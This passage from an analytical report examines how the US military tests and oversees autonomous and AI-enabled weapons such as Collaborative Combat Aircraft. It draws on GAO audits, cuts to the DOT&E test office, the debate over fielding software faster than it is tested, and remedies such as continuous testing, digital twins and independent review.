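The bill largely supports the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons, and the committee urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill's provisions would be most useful after something goes wrong. Investigators of the 2003 Patriot losses disagreed about whether the radar had detected a real aircraft or interference, and a complete record of the data behind the attack might have settled the question. Manual control is harder to guarantee, because operators can control an uncrewed jet manually only while its radio link works.

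### What auditors and expert panels found

In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a study of how the Air Force tests AI. Its panel of outside experts found that the service was at an early stage of using modern AI and had no standard, repeatable way to test it. The panel recommended putting a senior leader in charge and testing continuously, from design to use. The study is now mainly useful as history, because it came out about two years before the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft flew and the Air Force has since gained a lot of experience with AI in flight.

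The Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems covers emergent behaviour, among other problems. Its advice is useful to engineers who are new to testing such systems. But according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), Pentagon testing guidance is generally not binding, and only policy requires programmes to act.

GAO therefore examined the policies in a study that took more than two years. Its auditors visited a test organisation in each of the three military departments, interviewed officials and reviewed documents from eight weapon programmes. They then compared their findings with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models, and asking users for feedback throughout.

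Pentagon policies included some of these practices for software programmes and urgent purchases, but mostly left them out for major programmes and for the "middle tier", a faster route meant to take no more than five years. Those two routes account for most of what the Pentagon spends on buying weapons.

GAO made 13 recommendations, mainly that the Pentagon and the services write the four practices into their policies. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, but GAO has found that it often accepts advice on buying weapons without fully carrying it out. The comparison with companies is also limited, because a company can get its product back from customers and learn how it performed, while an air force can't learn how its aircraft will perform in a war until the war happens.

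GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes. Its auditors used programme documents, interviews and a questionnaire, so some of the evidence is self-reported by programme offices. Of 40 middle-tier programmes that started between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology. Few programmes reported testing a complete digital prototype in a digital version of its operating environment, one of the cheaper ways to find faults before flight.

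None of the assessment's reviews of individual programmes covers Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The reviews do include the Navy's MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker, and a sensor upgrade for the F-22, the fighter whose pilot directed an uncrewed jet in October. GAO chose programmes by their cost and stage of development, so the new jets' absence does not reflect on their quality. But the best-known annual audit of American weapons therefore gives no independent view of their schedule, technology or testing.

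The newest audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on 14 October 2026 and examines how the Pentagon oversees the responsible use of AI. By February the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI, and those GAO examined included automatic target recognition. The office in charge has had trouble getting other parts of the department to work together and finding enough qualified staff. GAO recommended that the office settle who does what in the forum where officials discuss these problems, and how often the forum should meet.

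NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes officials as saying that AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. This is a warning about oversight, but it doesn't show that a particular recogniser or planner is unsafe, because software can be good or bad whether or not the project completed its paperwork.

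### A smaller test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. The order left the office with 46 people (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader), about half the 94 that press reports said it had before. It also lost its contractors. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed programmes down.

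The cut leaves fewer people outside the services who can examine a test plan, ask for a harder test or disagree with the conclusions. It does not directly reduce the number of test flights, because the services carry those out. If the office were responsible only for the 104 programmes in GAO's assessment, each person would have more than two, some of them as complicated as a nuclear submarine. A formation of jets needs even more attention, because reviewers have to understand several programmes and how they affect one another.

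Further reductions may follow. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its test ranges and reduce oversight of testing. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. But the Senate committee's bill would give the office a new responsibility for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt.

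A smaller office might still work well if much of its old work was duplication. Checking this would mean counting the serious problems DOT&E found that the services had missed or played down, and measuring how long its reviews delayed each programme. Without those figures, it is hard to test whether the lost staff were unnecessary or whether losing them is dangerous.

### Fielding faster than testing

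Schmidt, Guertin and Robert argue in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the Pentagon can now field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it. Schmidt and Guertin are former heads of DOT&E, so they know the subject well but also have a reason to defend the office. The three describe kill webs as tightly coupled and think failures often appear at the "seams" between systems, so one faulty update could disrupt many units.

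Schmidt and colleagues have good evidence on speed. Replicator, a Pentagon project to buy drones quickly, awarded prototype contracts in as little as 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older processes. The US Navy has updated the combat software of warships at sea. For the claim that testing is falling behind, they rely mainly on a 2024 study by the Defense Science Board. The board's members, who had access to officials and secret programmes, judged that the gap was widening but did not measure it. One possible measure is the share of software releases that reached units before anyone had tested them with the other systems in the network.

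The US Air Force argues that early use by ordinary crews finds problems sooner, so it held exercises with the jets in 2026, before operational testing was complete. GAO's auditors also want users and testers involved much earlier, which lends the argument some support. Trials of uncrewed boats have exposed the kind of problem that is better found before a war. In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, one boat stalled, and another company's boat ran into it and jumped over its deck, according to Reuters.

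The YFQ-42A's crash in April also gives the Air Force's argument some support, because the fault appeared while only a few of the jets existed. But the jet was flying from its maker's airport, so the crash is better evidence for flying early than for giving aircraft to ordinary crews early.

An exercise of 30 sorties has about a 96% chance of revealing a fault that appears in one sortie in ten, but about a 3% chance of revealing one that appears in one sortie in 1,000. The Air Force is therefore probably right about awkward controls, weak radios and slow maintenance, which crews will notice within days. Schmidt and colleagues make the better case about rare failures between systems, such as a wrong label that passes uncorrected through two translations and leads to an attack on a friendly aircraft.

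The F-35 shows how software can hold up a finished aircraft. In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s with an upgraded computer because the software for it wasn't ready. It began accepting them again a year later, with software that was good enough for training but not for combat. Pilots could start learning to fly them, in line with the Air Force's approach, but the Pentagon had a growing number of fighters that it could not use in combat.

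GAO's auditors disagree with supporters of faster fielding, who often blame testing for delays. The auditors compare testing to a "canary in the coal mine". Programmes often start with optimistic assumptions that testing shows to be wrong. If that is usually what happens, less oversight would let a programme finish sooner on paper, but its crews would discover the same faults later.

Independent testing is not enough by itself either, because it can make no difference if nobody has to act on the findings. Operational tests had revealed the Patriot's classification problem before the losses of 2003, but the developers did not fully fix it.

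The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Schmidt and colleagues also want faster testing, and suggest letting evidence from developmental tests count earlier towards the operational verdict. An Air Force test organisation independent of the programme office already observes some of the operators' exercises. The two sides still disagree about who should choose the hardest test cases, and whether someone outside the programme can report a failure that its managers would rather not discuss. On this point the record supports Schmidt and colleagues, because an organisation that has promised 500 jets by 2032 has a strong reason to interpret doubtful results generously.

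### How well the proposed remedies would work

Continuous testing means testing each change as engineers make it, instead of saving everything for one large trial. A network needs this because its members change often. If each of the formation's five members gets new software twice a year, something changes every five weeks on average. If a joint flight trial takes eight weeks to plan, fly and analyse, its results would apply to an earlier version of the formation.

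Computers can run regression tests overnight, which solves much of the timing problem. These tests are good at finding old faults that have come back, but they can find a new kind of fault only if someone has written a case that reveals it. Schmidt and colleagues hope that AI can help by generating test cases from a system's requirements. That would produce more cases, but each one also needs a right answer, so someone would have to decide what the formation should have done in each of 10,000 generated battles. It's easy to check automatically that no jet entered a no-fly zone, but much harder to check that the jets chose sensible tactics.

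Digital twins are detailed computer models of a particular system, ideally kept up to date with data from the real one. They let testers try a new version of the software thousands of times before anyone flies it. Schmidt and colleagues accept that simulation can't fully replace live trials, and they present the F-35's Joint Simulation Environment, which took years longer than planned, as both an achievement and a warning. GAO found in 2026 that few programmes had digital twins that fully met its standards. Simulating a network also requires a twin of every member, and engineers must update each twin whenever that member's software changes. If the radar's owners fall one version behind in updating its twin, the simulation no longer matches the real network.

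Monitoring systems after they are fielded would catch some of what the earlier tests missed. The Senate committee's proposed record of incidents includes near misses, which air forces have often failed to count. The record would be much more useful if it also included how many flights each system made and which software version it used, since a failure rate can't be calculated from a list of incidents alone.

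Engineers could also replay recorded missions through new software before releasing it, to see where its decisions differ from the old version's. Replay is cheap and uses real sensor data, including the clutter that simulations tend to leave out. It works best for testing recognition and fusion. It becomes misleading for tactics as soon as the new software makes a different choice, because the other aircraft in the recording still react to the old version's choices.

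Monitoring may reveal a problem only after someone has been harmed. It is a reasonable way to learn about a search pattern, but for attacks, the Air Force would need to watch the jets' choices while people still approve each one and count how often the software would have picked the wrong target.

Independent review is the cheapest of the four remedies, since even the old DOT&E had fewer than 100 government staff. It depends on the other three for evidence. Reviewers also need access to the digital models and raw results, and GAO recommends involving testers from the start of a programme, when they can still influence what it records. With only 46 people, DOT&E probably can't examine every software update. It could concentrate on a few questions where a mistake would do the most harm, such as what the jets do when the link fails during an attack, and require a joint test whenever any member's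 update could change the answer.
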